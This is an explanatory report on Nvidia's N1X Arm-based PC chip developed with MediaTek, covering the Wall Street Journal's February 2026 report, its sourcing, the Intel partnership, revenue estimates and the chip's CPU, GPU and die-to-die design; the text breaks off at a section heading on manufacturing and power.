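# Nvidia's Arm PC Chips with MediaTek, from the February 2026 Report to the Computers on Sale

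## What did the Wall Street Journal report, and what had Huang confirmed?

The N1X is a chip for Windows laptops and compact desktop computers that combines a main processor with an Nvidia graphics processor. Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the chips for training and running large AI models, developed it with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer best known for phone processors. Nvidia sells the platform as RTX Spark. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Is Taking On Intel and AMD With AI Chip for Computers* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented it at the Computex trade show in Taipei on 1 June 2026 for release in the fall. The first laptops went on sale in mid-October.

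On 22 February 2026, more than three months before the unveiling, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia laptop chips would go on sale that year in products from Dell, Lenovo and others. The newspaper said PC makers were already working on models with the MediaTek chip, and the first could appear in the first half of 2026. Nvidia did not expect a big profit from the business soon. Analysts told the Journal that the company wanted to keep a connection with consumers as AI comes to every device. Nvidia and its partners also hoped to make Windows laptops thinner and lighter, with long battery life, to compete more directly with Apple's MacBooks.

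*NVIDIA Inside*, Siegler's piece in the newsletter Spyglass, quotes long passages of the Journal article. *《華爾街日報》|輝達(Nvidia)重返 PC 戰場*, a set of study notes on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, gives a fuller text in English with a Chinese translation. The English wording matches where the two overlap.

The Journal described two Nvidia projects for PCs, which some readers found hard to tell apart. The headline of Thurrott's *Nvidia Poised to Re-Enter PC Market with Arm Chips* continues "… or x86 Chips … Or Something". One project is a partnership with Intel that combines Intel's main processors with Nvidia graphics. The other is the MediaTek chip, and the claims about Dell, Lenovo and the first half of 2026 are about that chip.

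### The basic hardware terms

The central processing unit, or CPU, runs the operating system and ordinary programs. It has relatively few cores, each of which quickly works through a long sequence of varied instructions. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to calculate the colours of millions of pixels for video games. AI models need similar calculations because they produce their output by multiplying very large tables of numbers, and so Nvidia, which made graphics cards for gamers, became the leading supplier of AI chips.

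Many recent PC processors also contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a smaller, low-power part used almost only for the arithmetic of AI models. eWeek's *Nvidia’s Next PC Play Is an AI Laptop Chip* noted that Microsoft's guidance for Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with extra AI features, emphasizes NPUs that can perform at least 40 trillion operations a second. The Journal's article does not mention an NPU.

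In a typical gaming laptop, the CPU and GPU are separate chips, and the GPU has its own memory and power circuits. A system-on-a-chip, or SoC, puts the CPU and GPU in one package, where they can share memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Tips Hand On N1 AI PC Chip Plans* illustrated the advantage with handheld gaming PCs, which run games well on 30 watts because they have no separate GPU or supporting hardware for one.

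The Journal's statement that SoCs are standard in smartphones but not yet widespread in PCs needs some qualification. Thin Windows laptops have long had a modest GPU on the same chip as the CPU, and Huang spoke in September 2025 of "an entire segment of the market where the CPU and GPU are integrated". The main thing these laptops lacked was a large GPU of the kind Nvidia makes.

Arm and x86 are instruction sets, the basic commands that a CPU can carry out, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". Software companies usually deliver a Windows program as a long string of these commands. An Arm processor cannot carry out x86 commands directly, so either the developer has to produce a second version of the program for Arm, or an emulator has to translate them. Microsoft's emulator for this is called Prism.

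Most Windows PCs have used the x86 instruction set, which Intel introduced with its 8086 processor in 1978. IBM chose a close relative of that chip, the 8088, for its 1981 Personal Computer. Other manufacturers copied the IBM machine, Microsoft sold them the operating system, and Intel made sure its new chips could run older programs. Developers wrote for x86 because their customers owned x86 machines, and customers kept buying those machines to run their programs. According to the Journal, Intel still had about 70% of the Windows PC chip market in early 2026. AMD, which also makes x86 processors, had most of the rest.

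Arm is a British company that licenses its processor designs to chipmakers. Those designs became standard in phones, where long battery life mattered and nobody expected to run old PC software. Apple began moving its Macs from Intel to Arm-based chips in 2020, but Apple makes both the computers and their operating system, so it could stop selling Intel models. No company has that power over Windows PCs. Microsoft makes a version of Windows for Arm processors, called Windows on Arm, but has to persuade PC makers, software developers and buyers to adopt it.

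### Named and unnamed sources

The evidence for the Journal's claims varied. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with Nvidia's supply chain for its statement that Dell and Lenovo were working on models. According to the summary in MT Newswires' *Market Chatter*, the same people provided the date, saying only that the first PCs "could" arrive in the first half of the year.

The article's opening sentence states more firmly, without citing a source, that the chips are "set to hit the market this year", with Dell and Lenovo among the brands using them. Further down, the Journal acknowledged that neither Microsoft nor Nvidia had said when the PCs would be available or which brands would sell them. The article quotes nobody from Dell or Lenovo. Nvidia and MediaTek did not immediately respond to MT Newswires' requests for comment.

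There was reason to trust the brand names more than the date. People in a supply chain are well placed to know which PC makers are designing machines around a chip, but they probably know less about when Nvidia and Microsoft will consider the chip and its software ready to sell.

The claim about profit also has no named source, but it is plausible because Nvidia's recent growth had come overwhelmingly from GPUs for AI models. Laptop chips would have to sell in enormous numbers to make a visible difference.

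Other parts of the story were already public. Intel and Nvidia had announced their partnership on 18 September 2025. Intel's *Webcast Replay* (2025) documents the accompanying press conference by both chief executives. Huang had publicly put the market at roughly 150 million laptops a year and called the part of it with integrated chips "largely unaddressed" by Nvidia. He had confirmed the work with MediaTek in January, three weeks before the article appeared.

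Some of this got lost as other outlets retold the story. eWeek kept the attribution to supply-chain sources, while Thurrott wrote that the PC makers "will begin selling" the machines. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Returning to Laptop CPUs With Arm N1 Chips in 2026* said the laptops would arrive "as early as 2026" and then added that supply-chain sources suggested a launch might come "even sooner", although the report dated from late February 2026, when the year had already begun.

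### The two warnings

The Journal named software compatibility as the main challenge for the MediaTek chip. Nvidia and its partners would have to get high-end games and other applications originally designed for "the Intel standard" (x86) to work on it. As a recent precedent, the Journal pointed to the AI PCs that Microsoft launched in 2024 with Arm-based chips from Qualcomm, an American maker of phone processors. Many gamers complained that their favourite games would not run on them.

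This was awkward because gamers were one of the groups Nvidia most wanted to reach. They know the company's graphics cards and will pay extra for hardware. The Journal found a 41-year-old gamer, Larry Xie, who expected gamers to rush to buy the chip if it could make a standard laptop outperform the best gaming machines, which was a very demanding condition. A few weeks earlier, HotHardware had expected "frankly middling performance" compared with traditional gaming laptops at a similar price, and wondered whether gamers would even want a machine that had to emulate their games.

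The other warning, about price, came from Jason Tsai, deputy director of the Taiwanese research firm Digitimes. He told the Journal that Nvidia would need to keep the price of PCs with the chip between $1,000 and $1,500, or "it may remain a niche luxury product."

Tsai's price range was one analyst's judgment, and the article gives no calculation for it. There were signs that Nvidia would struggle to meet it. The most similar existing chip was the GB10, which Nvidia and MediaTek had made for the DGX Spark, a small Linux computer for AI developers. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang confirms the upcoming N1 APU* put the DGX Spark's price at $4,000. The magazine pointed out that the machine has 128 gigabytes of memory and specialised networking hardware, and that Nvidia never meant it to be cheap, so a laptop could cost much less. But memory was in short supply in early 2026. HotHardware said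 the shortage left Nvidia "fighting an uphill battle", and noted that laptops with AMD's comparable chip, the Ryzen AI Max, were also expensive.

### What Huang said in January

Huang made his remarks on Friday, 30 January 2026, around Nvidia's year-end party in Taipei. In *Jensen Huang rocks floral shirt at Nvidia’s year-end party*, Bruyas (2026) reported for the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS that Huang had confirmed Nvidia was developing a system-on-a-chip with MediaTek. Huang described it as a low-power, high-performance chip with a wide range of uses, for computers with strong AI capabilities. He declined to give timelines or technical details.

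Most English-language technology sites relied on a different account, from the Taiwanese news group UDN. Several quoted Huang as saying the chip was for "AI computers". TweakTown's *NVIDIA teases 'major release' of a new chip* puts that phrase in quotation marks and credits its information to UDN's financial site and to VideoCardz, a hardware news site.

Tom's Guide's *Watch out, Intel* drew on the same UDN account and gave a longer version of the remark, saying the chip is for PCs with "powerful AI capabilities". That is close to what Bruyas reported independently. UDN publishes in Chinese, so the English wordings are translations, and "AI computers" looks like a shortened one. The longer version suggests an ordinary PC that is good at AI tasks rather than a new category of machine. Huang's description of the chip's efficiency also varies, from "low power consumption but excellent performance"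 in Tom's Guide to the shorter "low-power but very powerful" in the Journal.

Huang therefore confirmed the partner, the type of chip, the emphasis on low power and the intended use in PCs. He did not confirm a launch date, a price, a performance figure or the brands that would sell the computers. Some coverage makes it easy to think otherwise:

- Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Actually Has a Major Release Planned for Gamers This Year*, gave a launch in the second half of 2026 right beside Huang's remarks, but did not attribute the date to Huang.
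- TweakTown mixed his comments with a rumour that the chip would match the RTX 5070, one of Nvidia's graphics cards for desktop PCs.
- Chen and Chen, in *Jensen Huang touts MediaTek-powered AI PC roadmap*, used the word "roadmap" in the headline of their Digitimes article, though by Bruyas's account Huang had given no dates at all.

The Journal fairly called the January remarks an informal disclosure, but they were not the first. A year earlier, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Nvidia had unveiled Project DIGITS, the $3,000 computer it later renamed DGX Spark. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says company has plans for desktop chip designed with MediaTek* (2025) reported that the machine contained a new CPU that Nvidia and MediaTek had worked on together, that MediaTek would be free to sell it, and that Nvidia had further plans for it. When analysts asked about those plans, Huang said they would have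 to wait, and added, "You know, obviously we have plans." The quotation is in the longer version of the Reuters story. The main thing he added in January 2026 was that the chip was for PCs with strong AI capabilities.

### The names N1 and N1X

The names N1 and N1X appear neither in the text of the Journal's report on cnyes nor in the passages that Siegler quoted. Other outlets added the names, correctly identifying the chip, and many articles present the report as news about "the N1X". TweakTown's *Dell and Lenovo laptops with NVIDIA's new CPU are launching soon*, for example, summarised the report as being about the "N1 and N1X chips", and Notebookcheck wrote that, according to the Journal, the N1X might arrive sometime in 2026.

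Huang used the name N1 officially at the September 2025 press conference with Intel. To make clear that the new partnership would not disturb Nvidia's work with Arm, he said, "We also have a new Arm product that's called N1." He said it would go into the DGX Spark and "many other versions of products like that". PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1* both took this as confirmation that the N1 and the GB10 were the same chip.

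Huang did not use the name N1X on that occasion. Several sites wrote in January 2026 that he had confirmed the names N1 and N1X, but their quotes from him contain neither, and Bruyas does not name the chip. Before the unveiling in June, the name N1X came from leaks. Reports in 2025 assigned the N1X to desktops and the N1 to laptops, but Nvidia ended up using the N1X in both and giving the name N1 to a smaller version.

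### The leaks before the report

Rumours of an Nvidia PC processor had circulated for years. OSnews recalled that Reuters had reported, well before CES 2025, that Nvidia was working on a CPU to challenge Intel, AMD and Qualcomm in personal computers. AleksandarK's *New Arm CPUs from NVIDIA Coming in 2025* cited a Digitimes report that Nvidia and MediaTek would enter the high end of the consumer market that year. By May 2025 the trade press expected the two companies to show the N1X and N1 at Computex later that month, although TrendForce's *NVIDIA, MediaTek to Debut Joint PC Chips at Computex 2025* (2025) cited warnings that technical problems could, in the worst case, delay the launch to 2026. In July a result for the N1X turned up on Geekbench, a widely used speed test. According to Tom's Hardware, it seemed to confirm a 20-core CPU and a GPU with 6,144 of Nvidia's arithmetic units, the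 same number as in the RTX 5070. The chips did not launch in 2025. Notebookcheck attributed the delay to supposed "bugs and software issues", and Zuhair mentioned reports that Nvidia had been dissatisfied with early versions of the chip, but neither explanation came from Nvidia.

Digitimes had already reported before Computex 2025 that Asus, Dell and Lenovo were developing N1X desktops and laptops, so even the brand names in the Journal's report were not new. Digitimes also expected that the chips might not ship in meaningful volume until the second half of 2026, a more cautious forecast than the Journal's sources gave nine months later.

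## Why did Nvidia want a PC processor, and why with MediaTek?

Nvidia had sold graphics chips for PCs for about 30 years when these leaks began to circulate, but it served only part of the laptop market. At the September 2025 press conference with Intel, Huang said the company mainly served gaming laptops and workstations. "And we're very successful there," he added, according to Wccftech. He put the laptop market at roughly 150 million a year, and most of those laptops use the graphics built into their processor, which usually comes from Intel or AMD.

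A thin laptop has little room or battery power for a second large chip, and a PC maker that buys an Intel or AMD processor gets graphics with it. A better graphics card would therefore not have got Nvidia into those machines. Nvidia needed its own processor, or a processor maker willing to put an Nvidia GPU in the same package. It pursued the first option with MediaTek and the second with Intel.

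AI agents gave Nvidia another reason to want a PC processor. The day after the June unveiling, Huang told reporters that PCs were the largest group of "edge devices", which do their computing where the user is instead of in a data centre. "40-year-old PCs must be redesigned for the era of AI agents," he said, as quoted by Choi and Jeong (2026) in *NVIDIA Chip Supply Still Tight... HBM Partners Worldwide Mobilized*. In his keynote he had described an agent that could read its owner's files and help with research, according to Chan and Wu (2026) in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia is ‘reinventing the personal computer’*.

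An agent of this kind needs a powerful GPU, unlike word processing or web browsing. Many agents that run in data centres will use Nvidia chips, but Nvidia loses any of that work that moves to laptops with Intel, AMD or Apple graphics. It wants a PC chip partly to guard against that loss.

### What the laptop market could be worth

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93%, according to Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026), written for the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. The other $8.2 billion or so came from what Nvidia calls Edge Computing. That revenue grew 42% in a year, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

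How much could laptops add? Suppose PC makers paid $500 for each chip. The figure is an assumption, and a generous one for an ordinary laptop: it would be a third to a half of the whole price in the $1,000 to $1,500 range that Jason Tsai of Digitimes recommended. Multiplying it by different shares of Huang's 150 million laptops gives these results:

| Share of laptops | Chips a year | Revenue a year | Revenue a quarter | As a share of $107.6 billion |
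|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 million | $0.75 billion | $0.19 billion | 0.2% |
| 10% | 15 million | $7.5 billion | $1.9 billion | 1.7% |
| 100% | 150 million | $75 billion | $18.8 billion | 17% |

If Nvidia sold a chip for every laptop in the world, it would bring in about a sixth of what it already earns from data centres. Its data-centre revenue rose by nearly that much, close to $19 billion, from one quarter to the next. A 10% share of laptops would be a remarkable success for a newcomer, but it would add less than 2% to what Nvidia earns from data centres.

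The N1X goes into expensive computers, so its price may be well above $500. Doubling the price would double every revenue figure in the table, but revenue from a 10% share would still be less than 4% of data-centre revenue, and MediaTek would have to be paid out of it. In Nvidia's smaller segment, however, an extra $1.9 billion a quarter would mean growth of about 23%. PC chips could therefore matter a good deal to the people who run Nvidia's consumer business but very little to its shareholders. This is consistent with the Journal's statement that Nvidia did not expect a big profit soon.

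### Tegra, Windows RT and the attempt to buy Arm

Nvidia had tried to enter this market before. It released its first Tegra chip in early 2008, according to HotHardware. Tegra was a system-on-a-chip that combined Arm CPU cores with Nvidia graphics, designed mainly for phones, tablets and other small devices. Several well-known Android tablets used it, but in phones it had a serious weakness because Qualcomm and MediaTek could supply a processor together with a modem, the part that connects a phone to the mobile network. Nvidia bought the British modem company Icera for $367 million in 2011, but it failed to catch up and began closing the modem business in 2015.

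Nvidia's best chance in PCs came in January 2011, when Microsoft announced at a trade show that the next version of Windows would run on Arm chips, including Nvidia's. At the same show, Huang presented Project Denver, Nvidia's plan to design its own Arm CPU cores for computers from PCs to supercomputers. Microsoft released the Arm version, Windows RT, in October 2012, along with its first Surface tablet, which used Nvidia's Tegra 3 chip and started at $499.

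A large part of the trouble with Windows RT was that it looked almost exactly like Windows 8 but could not run the Windows programs buyers already owned. Those programs were written for x86 processors, and Microsoft had supplied no emulator. Buyers got a version of Office and access to Microsoft's new app store, which still had few apps. For a similar price they could buy an iPad, which had far more apps, or a cheap x86 laptop that ran their existing programs.

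Sales were poor. In July 2013 Microsoft cut the tablet's price by $150 and wrote off $900 million, mostly because unsold Surface RT tablets and their parts were worth less than its accounts had assumed. Microsoft used Nvidia's next chip, the Tegra 4, in the Surface 2 later that year, but chose an Intel chip for the Surface 3 in 2015. Other PC makers had already abandoned Windows RT.

The Nintendo Switch shows that the hardware was not the whole problem. Nintendo launched the console in March 2017 with a version of the Tegra X1, and went on to sell more than 150 million. Its successor, the Switch 2, also has an Nvidia chip. Nintendo controlled the machine and its operating system, game studios wrote or adapted their games for that one chip, and buyers did not expect the console to run old PC programs. Nvidia could clearly make a popular Arm chip for consumers under those conditions, but old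 software mattered most on Windows.

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm itself from its Japanese owner, SoftBank, for $40 billion in cash and shares. Many of Nvidia's competitors were Arm customers, and some feared Nvidia would gain control over designs they depended on. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase in December 2021, and regulators in Britain and the European Union were also investigating. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, and SoftBank kept $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

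Nvidia could still make an Arm PC chip after the failure because it kept a 20-year licence to use Arm's technology. The PC project began soon afterwards. According to *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Is a Direct Shot at the PC Market* (Mujtaba, 2026), Nvidia said the project started about three years before the June 2026 unveiling and named Microsoft, Arm and MediaTek among the partners.

### What MediaTek brings, and what it gets

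Nvidia could by then design a large Arm processor without help, and was already selling one, called Grace, for data centres. But a laptop processor has to run on a battery and is idle much of the time, while a server processor runs on mains power and is busy for most of the day. To make a battery last, the designers have to slow or shut down parts of the chip for fractions of a second and wake them again without the user noticing. They also have to include the other parts a PC needs, such as controllers for screens and USB devices.

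MediaTek had done this work for years in phones, and it also made chips for Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops that run Google's operating system. Huang gave this as his reason for choosing the company. He brought MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, on stage at the June event and said Nvidia needed a powerful but energy-efficient chip for agents that run on the user's own device. Choi and Jeong report that he described the result as Nvidia's GPU combined with MediaTek's low-power design.

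The other contribution Nvidia lists is connectivity. MediaTek makes Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips as well as modems, so it has the kind of expertise that Nvidia had bought with Icera and then given up. The two companies had also partnered before. In 2021 they announced work on a laptop design that paired a MediaTek processor with a separate Nvidia GPU, and in 2023 they agreed to develop chips for cars.

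Nvidia and MediaTek extended their partnership on 31 August 2026. In the joint announcement, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that it had invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds. The companies said they would continue to work on "multiple generations" of chips for RTX Spark and DGX Spark.

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares in the borrowing company at a price fixed in advance. For example, a $1,000 bond might convert into ten shares at $100 each. If the shares rise to $130, the lender can convert the bond into shares worth $1,300. If they fall to $70, the lender can keep the bond and get the $1,000 back when it comes due, provided the company can still pay. In return, lenders usually accept a lower interest rate than on an ordinary bond. The announcement did not include an interest rate, repayment date or conversion price for the MediaTek bonds, so the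 $3.5 billion figure alone is not enough to calculate the size of the stake Nvidia could obtain.

The agreement covers AI data centres and cars as well as PC chips, so not all of the sum is for PC chips. Data centres take up the most space in the announcement. Under the agreement, MediaTek, which designs custom AI chips for large cloud companies, adopts NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' chips to Nvidia equipment. A cloud company could then order its own AI chip from MediaTek and install it in an Nvidia-style rack.

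MediaTek gets $3.5 billion in funding, a part in a premium Windows PC, and a stronger offer to the cloud companies that are spending most heavily on AI. Nvidia gets a way to keep some business from customers who want their own chips. Nvidia set no dates or number of PC generations in the agreement, and MediaTek warned that its "implementation, success, and commercial outcome" were uncertain. Companies routinely add such warnings, but "multiple generations" is still a statement of intent rather than an order for chips.

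### The plans for N2X and N3X

Huang had been more specific in June, when he said the N1X would have successors called N2X and N3X. Choi and Jeong, who reported the remark, mistakenly said the DGX Spark uses the N1X, but the successors' names are clear enough.

Nvidia also showed a roadmap with a new generation every two years. Mujtaba described it as follows:

| Launch | CPU design | GPU design | Memory |
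|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Grace | Blackwell | LPDDR5X |
| 2028 | Vera | Rubin | LPDDR6 |
| 2030 | Rosa | Feynman | not announced |

Each generation is to have a larger and a smaller version. N2X and N3X are presumably the larger chips of 2028 and 2030, but neither account links the names to the dates.

Nvidia also uses the CPU and GPU names for its data-centre products. Vera and Rubin, planned for PCs in 2028, were already in use together in data centres by the autumn of 2026. Nvidia evidently plans to develop its most expensive technology for data centres and bring it to PCs later. That should make each PC generation much cheaper to develop than one designed from scratch, although the technology still has to be adapted to a laptop's battery and cooling.

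### The second route, through Intel

The September 2025 partnership with Intel would put Nvidia graphics into laptops without requiring a move away from x86. Intel is to make a system-on-a-chip that joins its own CPU to an Nvidia RTX GPU chiplet, a small piece of silicon designed to be combined with others in one package. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would link the two. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the product would also have unified memory, a single pool that the CPU and GPU share, according to CRN Asia's *Intel-Nvidia deal will create ‘new class of integrated graphics laptops,’ Huang says*.

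Under the deal, Nvidia expects to be "quite a large supplier" of GPU chiplets for Intel's PC chips, in Huang's words, and to buy custom x86 processors from Intel for its data-centre systems. Nvidia also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel's common stock at $23.28 a share, and completed the purchase in December 2025. The purchase made Nvidia a part-owner of Intel immediately, unlike the MediaTek bonds.

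Huang estimated that the deal opened up a market worth as much as $50 billion a year. CRN Asia makes clear that this figure covered PC and data-centre products together, though some headlines could suggest he meant laptops. It was an upper limit on the size of the market and included no forecast of Nvidia's share. When he gave the estimate, $50 billion was about 22% of Nvidia's annualised revenue, based on that autumn's $57.0 billion a quarter. A year later, quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, and $50 billion was about 11% of the annualised total.

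Neither chief executive gave a date for the joint PC chip. The best information since then comes from leaks in June 2026. Liang (2026), in *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028*, wrote for Digitimes that Intel's internal roadmap listed the chip for the first quarter of 2028. TechSpot also reported early 2028, "barring delays", and warned that Intel's plans were probably still changing. The chip is reportedly code-named Serpent Lake and has a GPU from Nvidia's Rubin generation. TweakTown's *Intel CEO confirms ongoing collaboration with NVIDIA on new products* reports that Intel's chief executive has confirmed since the announcement that the joint work continues, but the code name and timing remain unofficial.

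Nvidia is helping Intel defend x86 while trying to sell PC makers an Arm chip, partly because the two chips have different schedules. The N1X reached buyers in 2026, while the Intel chip may not arrive until 2028. They also carry different risks. An Intel chip would run existing Windows programs directly and reach PC makers through the company that already supplies most of their processors, but Intel would control the main product and Nvidia would supply a component. With the N1X, Nvidia puts its own name on the whole platform and decides what comes next, but it also takes on the software problem that made Windows RT fail.

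Huang said in September 2025 that Nvidia remained "fully committed" to its Arm products and had "lots of customers for Arm". He also pointed out that most of the world's businesses still used x86. He was talking about data centres, but the point applies at least as well to office PCs. If Windows on Arm finally succeeds, Nvidia has its own processor, and if buyers stay with x86, it can still supply the graphics. It would be awkward for Nvidia if two laptop chips with its technology competed for the same customers in 2028, with Intel's sales force selling one of them.

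### A lasting strategy or a side project?

Mujtaba considers the roadmap the main difference from earlier attempts to establish Windows on Arm. PC makers and software developers have to invest in a new platform before it has many users, and they are more likely to invest if they expect a second and third generation. He also argues that Nvidia starts with an advantage Qualcomm lacked, because Nvidia's graphics drivers and AI software already run on millions of Windows PCs. Neil Shah, co-founder of Counterpoint Research, told Chan and Wu that the announcement was "revolutionizing" what PCs would look like over the next ten years.

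PC makers have their own reason to take part. Siegler expected them to promote their connection with Nvidia, hoping to benefit from its reputation, because fewer consumers pay attention to PCs and Nvidia is the company they associate with AI. He also thought Nvidia's wealth would help with marketing. Nvidia can afford several bad years with a product, while a smaller chipmaker might have to abandon it after one. The $3.5 billion Nvidia put into MediaTek equaled about five days' profit in its latest quarter.

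The same wealth is the reason to doubt how much the PC chip matters to Nvidia. In the speech that introduced RTX Spark, Huang called the Vera processor for data centres "our new major growth driver". The Associated Press account by Chan and Wu does not report him saying that of the PC chip. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) described the launch as an attempt to diversify into consumer products while data centres brought record profits, an aim that is reasonable but hardly urgent.

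The PC chip also takes up attention and manufacturing capacity. Wccftech argued that launching it during a boom in data-centre construction was a big bet, because it would use a large amount of Nvidia's supply-chain resources. Huang said in June that Nvidia could not meet demand for its AI chips. But PC and data-centre chips only partly compete for the same supplies. The bottlenecks he mentioned included high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside data-centre GPUs, and silicon photonics, which carries data as light. The N1X uses ordinary low-power laptop memory. That memory was also scarce, but giving up the PC chip would not have freed an equal number of data-centre GPUs.

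The evidence so far suggests that PCs are a side business Nvidia can keep going for a long time at little cost. The revenue alone is too small to justify the project. The stronger reasons for it are that Nvidia reuses designs it has already paid for, keeps developers and gamers on its software, and has a product ready if AI agents move onto people's own machines. Even so, the N2X would be at risk if the first generation sold badly and Nvidia needed its engineers elsewhere.

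Huang will no longer make that decision. He resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November 2026, less than a month after the first RTX Spark laptops went on sale. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, took over temporarily while the board looked for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Five days later, Kress said with the quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track". The only product she named in that statement was Vera Rubin, the data-centre system.

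## How is the chip built?

The N1X has two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. One die contains the CPU, the memory controller and most of the connections to the rest of the computer. The other contains the GPU. StorageReview (2026) reported from the June keynote that the two dies have 70 billion transistors in total.

Nvidia has said more about the inside of the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, than about the N1X. Nvidia (2025) described the GB10 in detail at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers. The N1X has the same two-die layout, maximum core counts and memory connection width, so the GB10 slides are the best guide to how the N1X is built.

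### Who designed what?

Nvidia calls the CPU "Grace", which is also the name of its data centre processor. In the June announcement, Nvidia (2026) wrote only that MediaTek "collaborated with NVIDIA on the custom CPU design". The trade press gives MediaTek more credit. ServeTheHome's *NVIDA Introduces RTX Spark* (2026) says MediaTek built the CPU cores, and heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor* describes the whole CPU die as commissioned work by MediaTek.

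Nvidia's own slides support the trade press. They include a diagram of which company supplied each part of the GB10:

| Part | Die | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | CPU die | Arm; MediaTek turned the designs into silicon |
| Memory controller and shared cache | CPU die | MediaTek |
| USB, PCI Express and power management | CPU die | MediaTek |
| Display processing | CPU die | Nvidia; MediaTek for the HDMI and DisplayPort outputs |
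| Link between the dies | Both | Nvidia |
| GPU, its cache and the video engines | GPU die | Nvidia |

HWCooling's *GB10 or N1X?* (2025) concluded that MediaTek may be responsible for more of the processor than Nvidia, even if Nvidia's GPU is the main selling point. TechInsights' *Technical Report* (2026), from a firm that takes chips apart, records that the GB10's CPU die bears MediaTek's name and the date 28 August 2024.

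MediaTek designed the CPU die, using cores from Arm and a few parts from Nvidia, and Nvidia designed the GPU die and the link between the two dies. "Grace" is best understood as a brand name here, because the Grace processor in data centres has 72 cores from Arm's Neoverse line for servers, while the N1X has up to 20 from the Cortex line, which Arm develops mainly for phones.

Beyond the die and the wireless parts, MediaTek also lists power-management chips among its contributions.

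### The CPU

The full version has ten Cortex-X925 cores and ten Cortex-A725 cores. The X925 is large and fast, which suits work that keeps the user waiting, while the smaller A725 uses less energy and suits background tasks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) gives a peak clock speed of 4.1 gigahertz, or 4.1 billion cycles a second. Nvidia's specification table doesn't list CPU clock speeds, so testing is needed to find the usual speed with all 20 cores busy.

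Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* found that the GB10 has two groups of cores, each with five large X925s and five small A725s.

Each core has its own cache, a small, fast store for data it is likely to need again soon. Each group of ten cores shares another 16 megabytes, and a further 16 megabytes serves the whole chip. Fetching data from main memory can take hundreds of cycles, so these caches save the cores a lot of waiting. The chip-wide cache also saves energy by letting the CPU and other parts of the chip exchange data without going through main memory.

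The N1X has ten large Cortex-X925 cores. Android Authority notes that this Arm design appeared in 2024 and that MediaTek used a single X925 core in a phone chip, the Dimensity 9400. Sohail's *RTX Spark Features Altered Cortex-X925 Cores* describes a die analysis that found differences from the Dimensity 9400's version, including features that MediaTek also used in the later Dimensity 9500. These differences partly justify the word "custom" in Nvidia's announcement, but the cores are still adapted from Arm's, whereas Apple designs its own.

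### The GPU

The GPU belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and has up to 6,144 CUDA cores. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for running general calculations on its GPUs, and a CUDA core is one of the simple arithmetic units that perform them. Nvidia groups the cores in blocks of 128, so the full GPU has 48 blocks. Each block also has tensor cores, which multiply the tables of numbers in AI models, and a unit for ray tracing, which simulates how light travels through a scene.

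Nvidia rates the GB10's GPU at 31 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. A CUDA core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, which Nvidia counts as two operations. The rating therefore implies a clock speed of about 2.5 gigahertz:

6,144 cores × 2 operations × 2.52 billion cycles a second ≈ 31 trillion operations a second

Nvidia compares the N1X to the laptop version of the RTX 5070, at much lower power, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is an AI "superchip" that will power Windows laptops*. Many articles instead compare it to the desktop RTX 5070 because the two have the same number of CUDA cores. The laptop version has fewer, at 4,608.

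HWCooling expected the chip to be significantly slower than the desktop card, even with the same number of cores, because it runs on less power and has slower memory. The GPU has 24 megabytes of cache to reduce trips to memory, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* notes that this is much less than the desktop card has.

### The link between the dies

The memory controller is on MediaTek's CPU die, so the GPU has to fetch any data not in its own cache through that die. HWCooling found this surprising. In AMD's comparable chips, the memory controller is on the same die as the GPU, which usually needs the most data.

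Nvidia's solution is NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip version of its NVLink connection. It carries about 300 gigabytes a second (GB/s) in each direction, enough for the GPU to use the memory at full speed. The companies also had to make sure that MediaTek's controller could handle the traffic from Nvidia's GPU. Nvidia says they modelled the GPU's memory traffic extensively and tested their hardware and software together using emulation, in which special equipment imitates an unfinished chip.

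Nvidia usually adds the bandwidth in both directions and advertises 600 GB/s. This has caused confusion because memory bandwidth is also measured in GB/s. The headline of Sohail's *NVIDIA’s Enters The PC Space With RTX Spark* puts "600GB/s Bandwidth" directly after the amount of memory, as if the memory ran at that speed, when it runs at half that.

The split design puts the GPU and memory controller on separate dies, so moving data between them takes more energy and time, though HWCooling could not say how much more. Heise online noticed that the video decoding circuits are on the GPU die. Chipmakers usually put them on the other die so that the GPU die can stay off while someone watches a film. Here it has to stay at least partly powered on, which is a drawback in a laptop designed for long battery life.

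### Manufacturing and power

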